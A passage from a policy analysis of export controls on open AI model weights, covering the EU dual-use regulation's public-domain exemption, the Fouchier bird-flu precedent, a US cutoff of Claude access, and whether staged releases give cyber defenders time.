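Even if the EU added weights to the list, the listed controls would still exempt software and technology "in the public domain", which means that people can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Ordinary copyright does not count as such a restriction. Most open-weight models would probably qualify once published, including K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot allows people to redistribute. A company in Germany could then send its copy to anyone in the world without an export licence. A downloadable model whose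 licence forbids sharing might not qualify.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers first publication, which matters most for limiting spread. In 2012, the Dutch government made the virologist Ron Fouchier apply for an export licence before publishing research on how H5N1 bird flu could spread between ferrets through the air. Fouchier objected that scientific publication should be exempt. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether such publication was exempt. The dispute concerned an earlier version of the regulation, which had a similar exemption.

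If the Dutch government was right, the EU could list dangerous weights and require a European developer to get a licence before uploading them. This would control publication while the developer still had the only copy. But the regulation controls exports from the EU, so it would not apply to models arriving from China. It would mainly affect Mistral and other European developers, whose Chinese competitors could continue to publish similar models.

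### Does restriction cause dependence or give defenders time?

Opponents of export controls argue that customers who lose one supplier will find another, often one that is harder for regulators to supervise. The best evidence comes from the American order of June 2026. Huxiu cites a Financial Times report that the order made a strong impression on European companies by showing that a foreign government could cut off an important service overnight. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that such a cutoff would hurt American AI companies as well as their European customers.

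Downloadable Chinese models offer some protection against this, because nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a copy on a company's own server. Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba and built Qwen models into its industrial software. If European companies replace Claude with such models, no developer will oversee the copies or be able to block dangerous users, as Claude's developer can.

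It is hard to know how many companies switched because of the order. Some may have switched to save money, since Huxiu also reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after the order, which would have attracted customers anyway. The order probably sped up a change that was already under way.

Chinese restrictions would make Europe's position worse. If China blocked the export of new weights, European companies could keep the copies they already have, but they would have to use newer Chinese models through an API, which means sending their data to the provider. The AI Office could no longer download and test these newer models without asking the developer. Europe would depend more on Mistral, or on closed models from the United States and China, which have both shown an interest in controlling them.

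Developers can also move abroad. Manus, a Chinese company that makes AI agents, had relocated to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects the draft to require a licence for similar takeovers, so moving abroad would not free a company from Chinese control. The requirement may work when officials can pressure the founders or the company still has business in China, but it would be harder to apply to a researcher who emigrates and starts again.

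Supporters of restriction can answer that even a few months' delay is useful if defenders get the model first. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, for example, gave selected organisations early access so they could look for weaknesses in their own software. According to Ding and Anderson, the Chinese developer Z.ai similarly carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. The warnings gave those organisations a chance to make repairs before attackers could download the model.

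The danger they were preparing for is real. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. Holding back the model might not have prevented the attacks, since the hackers could have used a different one.

How much a delay helps depends partly on what other developers do. If one company waits six months but a competitor publishes an equally capable model after two, defenders gain only two months. Similarly, Moonshot's filtering lowered K3.1 Pro's score on an internal hacking test to 81%, but DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. Defenders also need enough staff to use the extra time, and a hospital may take months to install a fix that a software company wrote in a day.

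A short wait between API launch and publication seems easier to defend than an indefinite ban, if businesses know its length in advance and can plan for it. Anthropic's customers could not plan in June, when they lost access to two models on a Friday evening and did not know when they would get it back.
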